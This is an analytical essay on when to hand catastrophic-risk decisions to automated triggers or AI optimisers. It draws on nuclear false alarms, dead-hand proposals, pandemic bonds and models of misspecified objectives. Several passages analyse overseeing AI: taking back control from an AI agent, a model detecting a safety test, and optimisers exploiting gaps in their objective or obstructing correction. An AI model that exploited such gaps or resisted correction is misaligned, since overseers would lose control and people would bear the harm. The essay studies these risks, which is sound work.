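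Removing the bias (*b* = 0) raises the limit on *L* only from 73 to 83, because ordinary mistakes were already causing little loss. The gain from better everyday decisions can never exceed 1/12, but the loss from a failure has no upper limit. When the possible loss is vast, the choice to delegate depends almost entirely on *e*, and a delegate's good record on routine decisions is little evidence about *e*.

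Testing can't easily establish the failure rate, just as random tests rarely expose a hidden loyalty. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 in 11,400, a tester would need about 34,000 trials without a failure.

People also fail catastrophically, however, and the inequality treats the minister as if she never could. If her own chance of a complete failure is *h*, the condition becomes

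$$b^2 + (e - h)L < \frac{1}{12}.$$

If the machine fails less often than she does, a larger *L* strengthens the case for delegating. If her failure rate *h* is 2 in 1,000 and the machine's rate *e* is 1 in 1,000, delegating is better however large the loss. Both sides of the debate can therefore appeal to the size of the stakes, but neither has good evidence on which decider fails less often. Even without that evidence, a principal can improve its position by limiting *L*. If the worst failure would be an extreme action, a cap can rule that action out, but it can't stop a delegate from failing to act.

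### When to take control back

So far the minister has chosen once and could not change the choice. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* models a supervisor who can switch back and forth between human and automated control, which matters because errors cluster. For example, an AI coding agent that misreads a failing test may edit the wrong file, and the confusing output can then lead it to make another mistake.

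The model represents this with a Hawkes process, in which each incident temporarily raises the rate of further incidents. In simplified form, the rate at time *t* is

$$\lambda_t = \mu + \sum_{s < t} \phi(t - s)$$

where *μ* is the background rate and *φ* is the extra risk from an incident at an earlier time *s*, which fades as time passes. To see why clustering matters, suppose each incident directly triggers 0.9 further incidents on average. One initial error then leads to 10 incidents in total, counting itself. If checking halves the figure to 0.45, the total falls to fewer than 2.

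There is some evidence that incidents cluster. The researchers fitted the model to coding sessions from five software repositories and tested it on 78 other sessions, which contained 52 incidents. It predicted the incidents better than a similar model that ignored history. A second dataset, with 270 failures in 9,017 decisions, gave the same result. The researchers call these analyses exploratory, and their incident labels are provisional.

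The results about when to take over come only from simulations. The supervisor can leave a fixed AI policy in charge or pay for a human who directs the work and chooses how carefully to check it. A learned rule for switching between the two scored better than leaving either in charge throughout. When the simulation started under AI control, the human was in charge 0.9 per cent of the time if incidents triggered others at half the standard strength, 46 per cent at the standard strength and 74 per cent at 1.5 times that strength. Raising the fixed cost of human operation from 25 per cent below its standard level to 25 per cent above it cut the human's share of the time from 76 to 14 per cent and increased the number of incidents.

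For catastrophic risks, the assumptions matter more than these figures. The researchers assume that the supervisor sees every incident promptly and that checking makes each incident less likely to lead to another. They also assume that incidents become more frequent in bad periods but not more severe, and that checking doesn't affect severity. The supervisor controls only how urgently to seek a handover, so when it happens remains partly random. The researchers say that this doesn't represent an emergency stop and that critical incidents may need an immediate override.

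The switching rule therefore suits a system whose small errors give warning before it makes a large one. The rare failure in the extended delegation model might happen with no earlier incidents to learn from. The rule also suits Majone's agent better than his trustee. A supervisor who takes back control whenever the trade-off shifts against delegation can still make good use of an expert. But a laboratory or rival company that knows the supervisor will do this has no reason to believe the supervisor is bound.

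## Fixed triggers and their record

A supervisor who can take back control at any moment may still be too slow when a danger arrives in seconds. An automated trigger acts as soon as a measurement crosses a set threshold, and a threat backed by one is easier to believe. Engineers and officials have relied on triggers for decades in missile warning, finance and earthquake protection, so triggers have a longer record than most automated delegates.

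### Why most alarms about rare events are false

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000. A sensor detects every attack, but it also gives a false alarm once in 1,000 days. The chance that a given alarm is real is then

$$\frac{0.00001}{0.00001 + 0.99999 \times 0.001} \approx 0.01,$$

or about 1 per cent. The sensor is right on 99.9 per cent of days, but its false alarms are still 100 times as common as attacks. To make even half of the alarms real, engineers would have to reduce false alarms to one in 100,000 days, or 274 years, and nobody could run a test long enough to confirm that they had succeeded.

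A second sensor of the same quality helps a great deal if its errors are independent. If both must go off on the same day, false alarms fall to one in a million days, and a double alarm is about 91 per cent likely to be real. But if just 1 per cent of the first sensor's false alarms come from a fault that also affects the second, that likelihood drops to about 48 per cent. Requiring both alarms also means missing more attacks. If each sensor independently misses 10 per cent of attacks, a system that requires both alarms will miss 19 per cent.

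The chance that an alarm is real also changes with events. If a crisis raises the daily chance of attack to 1 in 100, an alarm from the single sensor is about 91 per cent likely to be real. A person who follows the news can allow for this, but a fixed threshold stays the same whatever is happening.

An alarm that is 99 per cent likely to be false can justify action if acting would prevent more than 99 times as much harm in a real attack as it would cause in a false alarm. Ordering bomber crews to start their engines probably meets this condition. Launching missiles does not, because it would start a nuclear war if the alarm were false and wouldn't stop the incoming missiles if it were real.

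### Missile warnings in 1979, 1980 and 1983

The real American warning system produced ambiguous signals far more often than the imaginary sensor. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater 1980), a report by two US senators, counted the conferences that duty officers held to evaluate these signals. From January 1979 to June 1980, the officers held 3,703 routine conferences and 147 about possible threats to North America, or about one every four days. Four signals led to a "threat assessment conference" with more senior officers. The causes were a falling rocket body, simulated data, a Soviet training launch and a bad computer chip. A trigger set to launch missiles at that stage would have launched them four times in eighteen months.

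On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed data from a simulated Soviet attack. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion. The data came from software used to test NORAD's computers, and it somehow reached the live displays. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the exact failure couldn't be reproduced.

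The screens showed 1,400 missiles, according to a later National Security Archive posting. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, without the president aboard. Missile crews went on the highest alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, says the alarm ended after six minutes, when satellite data had not confirmed any missiles.

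A faulty 46-cent chip caused the next serious alarm. NORAD constantly tested its lines to other command posts by sending messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. Early on 3 June 1980, the chip began replacing some zeros with 2s. Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, had told its duty officer to alert the bomber force on any indication of attack. The officer did so, and the crews started their engines. The instruction was in effect a fixed trigger, with a person passing on the signal.

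Within minutes, officers at all the command posts concluded that the data were wrong. The satellites and radars showed nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and different command posts were shown different attacks. The Pacific Command's airborne command post still took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat, because the procedure was already under way. Three days later NORAD recreated the fault while looking for its cause, and the bomber crews started their engines again. Strategic Air Command then told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should first compare NORAD's messages with data received directly from the sensors.

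Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not come close to launching a nuclear war, because people had evaluated the data correctly at every step. Defense Secretary Harold Brown assured President Carter that "human safeguards" would prevent any irreversible action. But the political scientist Scott Sagan argued, according to the National Security Archive's summary, that officers might have reacted more strongly if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time or if the two countries had been in a crisis. The faults also extended beyond one chip. *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, a 1981 report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, blamed poor management and inadequate computers, and in 1985 the GAO found that false events were still occurring.

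The best-known Soviet alarm occurred on 26 September 1983. A computer processing data from a new satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false and told his superiors so. He thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he distrusted the satellites. Ground radar also showed nothing unusual, as Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* recounts. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. Petrov was later reprimanded for not filling in his logbook properly, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Man Who Saved the World From Nuclear Annihilation Dies at 77*.

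That title probably gives Petrov too much credit. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, finds no evidence that higher command centres were preparing to treat the alarm as real. At worst, he argues, Soviet leaders would have sent a "preliminary command", which made it physically possible to transmit a launch order but did not order a launch. They would then have waited for confirmation, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. The Soviet Union could wait because its planners expected enough of its missiles to survive an attack.

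Other Soviet officers ignored machines too. In the mid-1970s, a malfunction sent about thirty missile command centres an automatic order to go on combat alert. Officers at all but one recognised the mistake and did not obey, whereas a program that followed any valid-looking order would have obeyed at every centre.

This record can't show how well people avoid the opposite error, dismissing a real attack. No country launched a nuclear attack in these years, so every alarm was false, and an officer who dismissed them all would always have been right. Podvig notes that Soviet operators tended to blame ambiguous signals on unreliable equipment. Hart and Goldwater wondered whether American controllers could have coped with a real attack if stray data had come first.

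### Perimeter and an American "dead hand"

The Soviet Union worried that an American strike could kill everyone with the authority to retaliate. Its Perimeter system addressed this with rockets that could transmit launch orders directly to missile silos. According to Podvig, the leadership first had to send a preliminary command authorising a reserve command post to act if certain conditions held. Before a launch order could go out, the post's staff had to confirm nuclear explosions and establish that both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post were gone.

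Accounts differ on whether a person had to give that order. RAND, an American research organisation, says Perimeter, often called Dead Hand, allows a launch without oversight from national leaders. RAND treats a false indication from the system as one of three main paths to accidental nuclear war. The National Security Archive calls Perimeter semi-automatic because a few officers in a bunker would launch the rockets. Soviet documents cited by Podvig show that officials in the 1980s discussed a fully automatic mode, to be switched on in a crisis after a warning to the adversary, but the idea lacked support and the system never operated that way. Someone in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation.

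Less is known about the present system. According to the blog Russian Defense Policy, Viktor Yesin, a retired general who commanded Russia's missile forces in the 1990s, says that Perimeter works and has even improved.

Perimeter's conditions made a false alarm much less likely. A nuclear explosion is harder to misidentify than a bright spot on a satellite image, and leaders who trust that retaliation will follow their deaths have less reason to launch on a doubtful warning. But the conditions weren't fully independent. A single accidental explosion near Moscow might have met several at once by also destroying communications.

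Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, propose an American system that would do more than Perimeter. The president would choose responses to various attacks in advance, and an AI system would detect an attack, select the matching response and direct the forces. Lowther and McGiffin argue that American leaders have less and less time to decide how to respond. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive and a submarine-launched one about 15, but a hypersonic cruise missile might take only six. They also consider building forces that could survive a first strike, striking first on the basis of intelligence, and putting adversaries under the same time pressure to make them negotiate. They find drawbacks in all three, and concede that AI has many failures and that there is no way to learn from practice in nuclear war. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, a report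 on the proposal, notes its "eerie similarities" to the Soviet system.

Five years later they added details in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks. The system would have a manual mode, which would remind the president of the response chosen in peacetime, and an automatic mode, which would carry out that response itself. A president could switch to automatic mode in a crisis and tell the adversary about the switch, much as the Soviet planners had discussed. Several algorithms of different designs would have to agree that an attack was under way, and a person would step in if they didn't.

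Under this proposal, a president would commit in advance to an automatic response. A president who has just learned of an attack might hesitate, and an adversary who expects hesitation might be tempted to strike. An automatic response removes that temptation if the adversary believes it will happen. However, a false alarm in automatic mode would also trigger the response, and a president would choose that mode in a crisis, when both sides are moving forces and their signals are hardest to interpret.

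O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, replies that the threat has changed less than Lowther and McGiffin think. Russia's new hypersonic glide vehicle is slower over long distances than an ordinary missile, so it gives leaders more warning. Submarines with cruise missiles have been able to threaten Washington for decades, and American missile submarines at sea would survive to retaliate. He also doubts that AI could cope with the data. AI can beat the world's best Go players when the position of every piece is certain, but in a nuclear crisis an enemy would plant misleading signals and attack sensors and communications. O'Brien would rather give the president more time through mobile command posts, sealed orders for submarine captains and an Air Force One that can refuel in flight. The US government has since pledged to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

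Agreement between algorithms wouldn't help much if they all received the same bad data. In June 1980, several programs at Strategic Air Command could have read NORAD's messages and all agreed that missiles were coming. Officers found the error by checking data that had not passed through the faulty chip. The proposal keeps the existing requirement that both satellites and radars detect an attack, which is a better safeguard. But the more false alarms that check eliminates, the longer it is likely to take, and the proposal is meant to save time.

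### Bonds that waited for the deaths

Many more mistakes are tolerable when a trigger releases money. The World Bank's pandemic bonds of 2017 raised $320 million, and similar contracts provided another $105 million of cover. If an outbreak met the contract's conditions, the investors' money would go to poor countries fighting the disease.

For Ebola, the conditions included at least 250 deaths, at least 20 of them in a second country. The outbreak that began in eastern Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,200 people, which made it the second deadliest on record. Only a few people died across the border in Uganda, so the bonds paid nothing. A separate cash fund in the same scheme had more flexible rules and paid about $60 million.

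The border condition made sense to investors, because an outbreak that spreads between countries is rarer and so cheaper to insure against. But it had little to do with how badly Congo needed help. Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist, argued in *Nature* in 2019 that the scheme's design suited investors better than the countries it was meant to protect, and that the money would do more good spent on preparedness.

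For a coronavirus, the contract also required twelve weeks to pass from the start of the outbreak. COVID-19 met all the conditions on 31 March 2020, two months after the World Health Organization declared an international emergency. The scheme then paid 64 countries a total of $195.84 million, an average of about $3 million each. This was the most it could pay for a coronavirus.

The trigger worked as the contract required in both outbreaks, without lobbying or delay by officials. The disappointing results came from the trigger's conditions. The twelve-week wait made investors unlikely to lose money on an outbreak that soon died out, but money helps most while an outbreak is still small enough to contain. Later in 2020, the World Bank dropped its plans for a second issue.

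### A rule that traders could see coming

Congo's outbreak would have followed the same course whatever the terms of the bond contract. But in financial markets, the people a trigger is meant to restrain can read the rule and act before it takes effect.

China introduced a circuit breaker for its stock markets on 1 January 2016. If the CSI 300 index of large companies moved 5 per cent from the previous day's close, trading would stop for 15 minutes to let people calm down. If it moved 7 per cent, trading would stop for the day. The market crossed both thresholds on Monday 4 January, the first trading day, and again on Thursday. On Thursday morning it took about 13 minutes to fall 5 per cent, but after the pause it fell the remaining 2 percentage points in only a minute or two. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

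The speed of the second fall suggests that traders rushed to sell before the market closed. A trader who would otherwise wait until the afternoon has to sell now if trading may have stopped by then, and each sale pushes the market closer to the threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect, and the Chinese regulator cited it when it suspended the rule. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov and colleagues built a model in which prices become much more volatile near the threshold, so the rule makes a halt more likely. They also report supporting evidence from market data.

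The circuit breaker didn't cause the whole decline. Investors were already worried about the weakening currency and the end of a ban on share sales by large shareholders, and prices kept falling for weeks after the rule was dropped. The narrow gap between the thresholds was probably part of the problem. American markets pause at falls of 7 and 13 per cent and close for the day at 20. In March 2020 they reached the first threshold on four days but never the second, though the two markets differ in many other ways.

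Similar behaviour could undermine a trigger for epidemics. If a city were set to close its borders automatically at 500 reported cases, residents would have a reason to leave at 450, and some would take the virus with them. In March 2020, when news leaked that Italy was about to seal off Lombardy, people crowded onto trains going south.

### Earthquakes, trains and reactors

Fixed triggers have had some of their best results with earthquakes, which can't adapt to a rule. The Japanese railway company JR East has seismometers that cut the power to its bullet trains when they detect dangerous shaking, which makes the trains brake automatically. On 11 March 2011 a seismometer on the coast detected the magnitude 9.0 Tohoku earthquake, and the trains were already braking when the strongest shaking arrived. A bullet train on a test run derailed near Sendai, but none carrying passengers did.

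Automatically braking trains when an earthquake is detected can be worthwhile even if most alarms are false. If an unnecessary stop costs $1 million in delays and a derailment would cost $1 billion, braking is justified when as few as about one alarm in 1,000 is real. No human controller could react as fast, but braking still takes time. In 2004 an earthquake in Niigata occurred so close to the track that a bullet train derailed at about 200 kilometres an hour, although nobody died.

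ShakeAlert, the earthquake early warning system run by the US Geological Survey (USGS), gives people a few seconds to take cover. On 4 December 2025 it sent an alert for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that never happened. The alert reached phones through the federal emergency system, the MyShake app and the phones' own operating systems, according to the agency's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026). In its preliminary analysis, the agency attributed the false alert to a combination of issues and said that the system had received data from five seismometers.

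Officials had earlier told the broadcaster KQED that at least four stations detected ground motion. ShakeAlert's operations lead, Robert de Groot, called it the first "through and through" false alert of its kind. Four stations are very unlikely to make the same mistake independently, so the errors probably had a common cause. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, linked the mistake to federal funding cuts and layoffs. The Interior Department called the cause "purely technical", according to a news report posted by the Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin. The USGS quickly cancelled the alert, and the main harm was probably needless fright and a little less trust in the next alert.

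The 2011 earthquake also set off the automatic shutdown at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Three of its six reactors were running, and control rods stopped the chain reaction in all three as designed. But the radioactive material in a reactor keeps producing heat after shutdown, at first about 6 or 7 per cent of the normal amount. The earthquake had cut the plant off from the grid, so diesel generators started automatically to power the cooling pumps. About 50 minutes later a tsunami flooded the generators. The cooling failed and all three reactors melted down.

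A more accurate seismic sensor would have made no difference, because the plant's designers had prepared for a much smaller wave than the one that hit. In 2008, engineers at TEPCO, the company that owned the plant, estimated that a wave could reach 15.7 metres, but TEPCO ordered more studies instead of building defences. The incentives that lead companies to put off expensive precautions could not affect the shutdown trigger, but TEPCO's managers still decided which dangers the plant would be protected from.

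Japan's public warnings underestimated the earthquake. The Meteorological Agency first estimated the magnitude at 7.9 because its rapid method, which works for ordinary earthquakes, couldn't properly measure one that large. The agency therefore initially predicted a tsunami of about 3 metres on the Fukushima coast.

### Which decisions suit a trigger

These cases involve five kinds of failure. Each has a remedy, but most of the remedies make some other problem worse.

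| Failure | Case | Possible remedy | Cost of the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm | NORAD, 1979 and 1980; ShakeAlert, 2025 | Require independent sensors to agree | More missed events, slower action |
| Missed or underestimated event | Japan's first tsunami warning, 2011 | Lower the threshold; use instruments built for extremes | More false alarms, more expensive equipment |
| Measure that doesn't track the harm | Pandemic bonds and Ebola in Congo | Accept any of several measures | More payouts for minor outbreaks, higher premiums |
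| People reacting to the rule | China's circuit breaker, 2016 | Space the lines further apart | Later intervention |
| Danger arriving by an unmeasured path | Fukushima Daiichi, 2011 | Search for other paths; let staff improvise | Continuing expense, and no guarantee of finding them all |

A trigger suits a decision best when a false alarm does little harm and people can soon undo the action. It also helps if the sensor measures the danger directly, if nobody can gain by acting before the threshold is reached, and if delays of seconds or minutes matter. Stopping a train before an earthquake meets all these conditions, but launching a nuclear missile meets only the last, and O'Brien disputes that such short delays matter for a launch.

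In many responses to catastrophes, only some steps suit an automatic trigger. In 1980 Strategic Air Command's rule got the bomber crews ready within minutes, while the decision to attack stayed with the president. An epidemic plan could work the same way. A sharp rise in a virus in wastewater could automatically release money for testing and send samples to a second laboratory, while health officials would decide whether to close schools. A false alarm would waste some tests. Officials should also be free to release the money before the threshold is reached, since the trigger may be measuring the wrong thing, as the bonds did in Congo.

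Triggers could stop some dangerous activities as well. A pressure sensor that seals a virus laboratory when containment fails resembles the train brake. A rule that halts the training of an AI model when it fails a safety test is harder to design, because the developer can influence the test and the model may detect that it is being tested. The rule might still be worth having if an outside body ran the tests, since an unnecessary halt would cost money but could be reversed.

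Prevention spending usually has no alarm to trigger it. Reserving a fixed share of revenue can protect the money from short-term politics, but it can't determine whether the next dollar should go to vaccines or wastewater monitoring. That choice requires comparing many options against an objective.

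## Optimisers: wrong objectives and unknown tails

A trigger can only do what its designers chose in advance, but an optimiser searches through thousands of options and may find an action that nobody listed. This is the main reason to use an optimiser, but it also makes a mistake in the objective more dangerous than a mistake in a trigger's threshold.

Suppose a government tells a program to minimise expected deaths from pandemics. On invented figures, vaccines and wastewater monitoring would cut these deaths from 10,000 a year to 4,000, while permanently confining every household would cut them to 100. The program chooses confinement because its objective gives no weight to schooling, freedom or deaths from other causes, such as untreated cancer. Nobody thought to forbid confinement because no official would have proposed it. If the designers now forbid it and the program's data include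 only confirmed deaths, its next choice may be to stop testing for new viruses.

An action that exploits one of these gaps scores better than one that does what the designers meant, so the more thoroughly the program searches, the more likely it is to find such an action.

### What the objective leaves out

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that removing political incentives from a decision doesn't remove preference divergence, because nobody can specify an objective completely and correctly.

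Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, work out when an omission becomes disastrous. In their model, people value several features of the world, and the objective mentions only some of them. All the features compete for limited resources. One of their examples is a program that ranks online content, where the designers care about advertising revenue (*A*), the quality of engagement (*B*), the diversity of content (*C*) and the well-being of the community (*D*). The value to the designers is

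$$A + B + C + D, \quad \text{where } A^2 + B^2 + C^2 + D^2 \le 100.$$

The best possible result is 5 of each feature, for a total of 20. But *A* and *B* are easier to measure, so the designers tell the program to maximise only those. Suppose the four features start at 2, 4, 6 and 6 (invented values), a total of 18, and none can fall below zero. The program ends with about 7.1 each of *A* and *B* and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. The total can rise close to 20 before it falls, so a trial that ended early would have looked like a success.

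The loss is limited here because diversity and well-being can't fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large under two conditions. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, which is typical when each feature becomes less valuable or more costly to increase as it grows. Second, at least one omitted feature must be able to fall very low. The result holds for any search method that continues until it can't improve the program's score. Both conditions seem plausible for the pandemic program, since a government can take away a great deal of freedom to prevent a few more deaths.

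Periodic correction can help. Suppose the principal inspects the world at regular intervals and can then change the objective or switch the system off. If the principal knows nothing else about the system, the safest policy is to switch it off immediately, for a gain of zero, because before the next inspection it might destroy a vast amount of something the objective omits for a trivial gain in something the objective lists.

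Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell get a better result by assuming that the system wastes nothing, changes the world slowly compared with the time between inspections, and doesn't obstruct changes to its objective. The principal can then list whichever features matter most at the moment and revise the list as those change, so that every step is an improvement. In the example, the principal would start with revenue and engagement, which are scarce, and change the objective before diversity and well-being became scarcer.

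The principal in this model can see all the features, including the omitted ones, but a change in the chance of a catastrophe is much harder to see. If a program saved money by letting laboratory containment deteriorate, and the yearly chance of a disastrous leak rose from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, decades of inspections would probably show only the savings.

Another solution is to require the system to leave every feature omitted from its objective unchanged. Any improvement in its score is then a real gain, but designers must find a way to make the system preserve many features that nobody has specified. In the model, combining this restriction with periodic correction leads to the best possible outcome, but it requires the assumptions behind both methods.

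### The best-looking option is usually overrated

Even with a complete objective, the program has to estimate how well each action would serve it. Some estimates will be too high and others too low, and the program picks the action with the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The optimizer's curse* that whoever chooses this way should expect to be disappointed, even if each estimate is unbiased.

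Suppose ten prevention programmes all have a true value of 0, and an analyst estimates each one with an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 1.54 on average. With three programmes it would be about 0.85, and with a million about 4.9. An optimiser that examines more options than a committee could will therefore tend to overestimate the value of its chosen option by a larger amount.

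The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best option, and its true value is no higher. The error in its estimate, meaning the estimate minus the true value, is therefore at least as large as the error for the best option. The best option's error averages zero, so the chosen option's error averages zero or more.

The curse is weaker when the options really differ. If three programmes are worth −1, 0 and 1, the expected disappointment is 0.54 and the analyst picks the best one 73 per cent of the time. The original paper gave 0.22 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler (2007) later corrected. Errors that all the estimates share also do less harm to the choice. If every estimate relies on the same guess about how likely a pandemic is, a bad guess raises or lowers them all together, though it could still lead the government to spend far too much or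 too little on pandemics overall.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian. The analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution for the true values of options of this kind, and moves each estimate towards its average. In the simplest case, the corrected value is

$$m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}\,(\text{estimate} - m)$$

where *m* is the average true value, *τ* is how widely the true values vary, and *σ* is the typical error of the estimate. With *m* = 0 and *τ* = 1, an estimate of 3 with an error of 2 shrinks to 0.6, while an estimate of 1.5 with an error of 0.5 shrinks only to 1.2. The second option is now the better choice.

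The correction works if the prior is right. A health ministry that has measured the results of hundreds of vaccination drives knows roughly how much those results vary. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, asks where the distributions would come from without such data. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), by a former analyst at the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues that the necessary data have never existed for novel causes and extreme events. The author describes guessing a probability of 1 in 10,000 for a future technology, then 1 in 100, and settling on 1 in 1,000 as a compromise.

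Many Bayesians reply that anyone who acts is implicitly betting on some probability, so it is better to write it down. The post argues instead that people can decide sensibly without expressing their ignorance as a probability distribution. Whichever side is right about people, a program that maximises expected value can't run without a probability.

### What eighty quiet years teach

The probability of a rare event is hard to estimate from experience. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war for about 80 years. If the yearly chance of nuclear war is *p*, and years are independent and alike, the chance of 80 years without one is (1 − *p*)^80. This falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3.7 per cent, so at 95 per cent confidence the record is compatible with any yearly chance from zero to 3.7 per cent. Lowering that upper limit to 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 years without nuclear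 war.

The record is even less useful for choosing between small probabilities. Eighty years without a catastrophe have a 92 per cent chance of happening if the yearly risk is 1 in 1,000, and a 99 per cent chance if it is 1 in 10,000. Someone who first thought these two levels of risk equally likely should now give the lower one a probability of about 52 per cent. Yet a tenfold difference in the initial risk was enough to determine whether the optimal spending in Jones's model was zero.

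With so little evidence, the estimate depends mostly on the prior. Statisticians have several standard priors for someone who starts out knowing nothing. The uniform prior, which treats every value of *p* as equally likely, gives a 1.2 per cent chance of nuclear war next year, while the Jeffreys prior gives 0.6 per cent.

Years are not independent or equally dangerous. The arsenals of 1946 were tiny, and a crisis can raise the danger for weeks. Analysts can also learn from close calls, which are more common than wars, such as the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. But they then have to estimate how likely each one was to end in war, and nobody has data on that either.

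The risk of events that would kill everyone is also harder to estimate because people can only look back on histories that they survived. Suppose 1,000 planets have a yearly extinction risk of 1 per cent and another 1,000 have a risk of 0.01 per cent. After 80 years, about 450 of the first group and 990 of the second still have inhabitants, and historians on all of them find no past extinctions. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this bias the "anthropic shadow" in 2010. Critics reply that survival is still some evidence of safety, because more than two-thirds of the inhabited planets in this example are the lower-risk ones. Philosophers haven't settled which reasoning is correct. The bias would be much smaller for a nuclear war that left many survivors.

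### When the worst outcomes dominate

Uncertainty about probabilities can overwhelm a cost-benefit analysis. Suppose the mildest grade of some disaster has a 1-in-10 chance and does 1 unit of harm, and each worse grade is a tenth as likely. If each grade is five times as harmful as the one before, the grades add 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 and so on to the expected loss, which totals 0.2. If each is 20 times as harmful, they add 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and so on, and the total has no limit.

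A distribution has a fat tail if extreme outcomes become less likely only slowly as they get worse. Weitzman (2008), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argues that ignorance itself fattens tails, and that Bayesian learning from data doesn't fully remove this effect. For example, a normally distributed quantity has about a 1-in-a-billion chance of landing more than six standard deviations above its average. If an analyst has to estimate the standard deviation from nine observations, a standard Bayesian calculation puts the chance at about 1 in 10,000. The chance is higher only because the analyst may have underestimated the spread.

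Weitzman combined fat tails with a common assumption in economics, that an extra dollar becomes more valuable without limit as people approach destitution. Under certain conditions the expected loss is then infinite, a result he called the dismal theorem. This seems to imply that society should give up almost everything it has to reduce the risk. In less extreme versions, fat tails can still matter more than the discount rate.

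Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, agreed that the choice of distribution is important but concluded that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which exclude many uncertain situations. In 2011, Robert Pindyck objected to the assumption that the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as people approach destitution. If that value has a limit, the infinity disappears, and a thin-tailed distribution can even justify spending more than a fat-tailed one. Weitzman (2011) replied that he was far more committed to his basic ideas than to the particular mathematics.

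These replies seem right about the infinity, but they don't give an optimiser a reliable answer. If several hazards each have an infinite expected loss, a program can't rank them. If the designers set a limit to avoid this, the program's spending may depend mostly on that limit, and they can't determine the right limit from observation.

### Tiny chances of enormous gains

A finite calculation can also lead to strange conclusions. Suppose a program can either save 1,000 people for certain or take a 1-in-10-billion chance of saving 10^16. The second number is more than a million times the present population, so it must include people who might live in the future. The expected number saved by the gamble is

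$$10^{-10} \times 10^{16} = 1{,}000{,}000.$$

A program that maximises expected lives saved takes the gamble and almost certainly saves nobody. Philosophers call this kind of verdict fanaticism, the view that for any certain good, a chance at a large enough prize is worth more, however small that chance is.

The best argument for fanaticism is that avoiding it also has drawbacks. A series of about 2,290 small trades leads from the 1,000 certain rescues to the gamble. Each trade reduces the chance of success by 1 per cent of its current value and raises the number of people saved by just over 1.3 per cent. Someone who prefers the certain rescues must either refuse one of these trades or hold inconsistent preferences, accepting every trade but rejecting the overall result. The same problem remains even if each trade raises the number saved a thousandfold. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas prove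 a general version in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, and Hayden Wilkinson defends the fanatical conclusion in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022).

Refusing a trade at some point seems less bad than letting 1,000 people die. The common defence of expected value, that it produces the best results in the long run, doesn't apply to this gamble, because a government would have to take it about 7 billion times to have an even chance of winning once.

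The estimates are also too unreliable to settle the choice. If the real chance is 1 in 100 trillion rather than 1 in 10 billion, the gamble saves only 100 people in expectation and the certain rescue is better, but nobody can tell these probabilities apart. Anyone who wants the program's money can therefore easily get it by describing a larger prize. In Bostrom's "Pascal's mugging", an unarmed mugger promises his victim an astronomical reward for handing over his wallet. A human official would dismiss such a promise. To refuse, a program with an unlimited objective would have to assign the promise a probability low enough to cancel the reward, and the mugger can always promise more.

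A common response is to ignore all chances below some threshold. But suppose the threshold is 1 in a million and each of 10,000 laboratories has a 1-in-2-million chance of causing a catastrophe. A program that assesses the laboratories separately ignores every one of them, though together they create a risk of about 0.5 per cent.

Fanaticism is a problem for optimisers whose objectives include vast stakes, but not for catastrophe prevention in general. For example, Shulman and Thornley's package of preventive measures passes its cost-benefit test even if future generations are given no weight.

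### Why hazards can't be assessed one at a time

A government with good estimates for every hazard could still go wrong by considering each one separately. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) begins with two disasters, each of which will halve consumption at a known future date. A society facing only one would pay up to 33 per cent of its consumption to avert it. A society facing both would pay up to 40 per cent to avert either one alone, because a loss hurts more when people are already poor. But it would pay at most 60 per cent to avert both, less than the sum of 80 per cent, because each sacrifice makes the next more painful.

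Suppose each of two disasters costs 35 per cent of consumption to avert. The benefit of averting each one exceeds the cost, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis recommends averting both. Averting both is better than averting neither, but averting only one is best.

More generally, the best set of disasters to avert is the one that maximises

$$\frac{1 + \sum B_i}{\prod (1 + K_i)}$$

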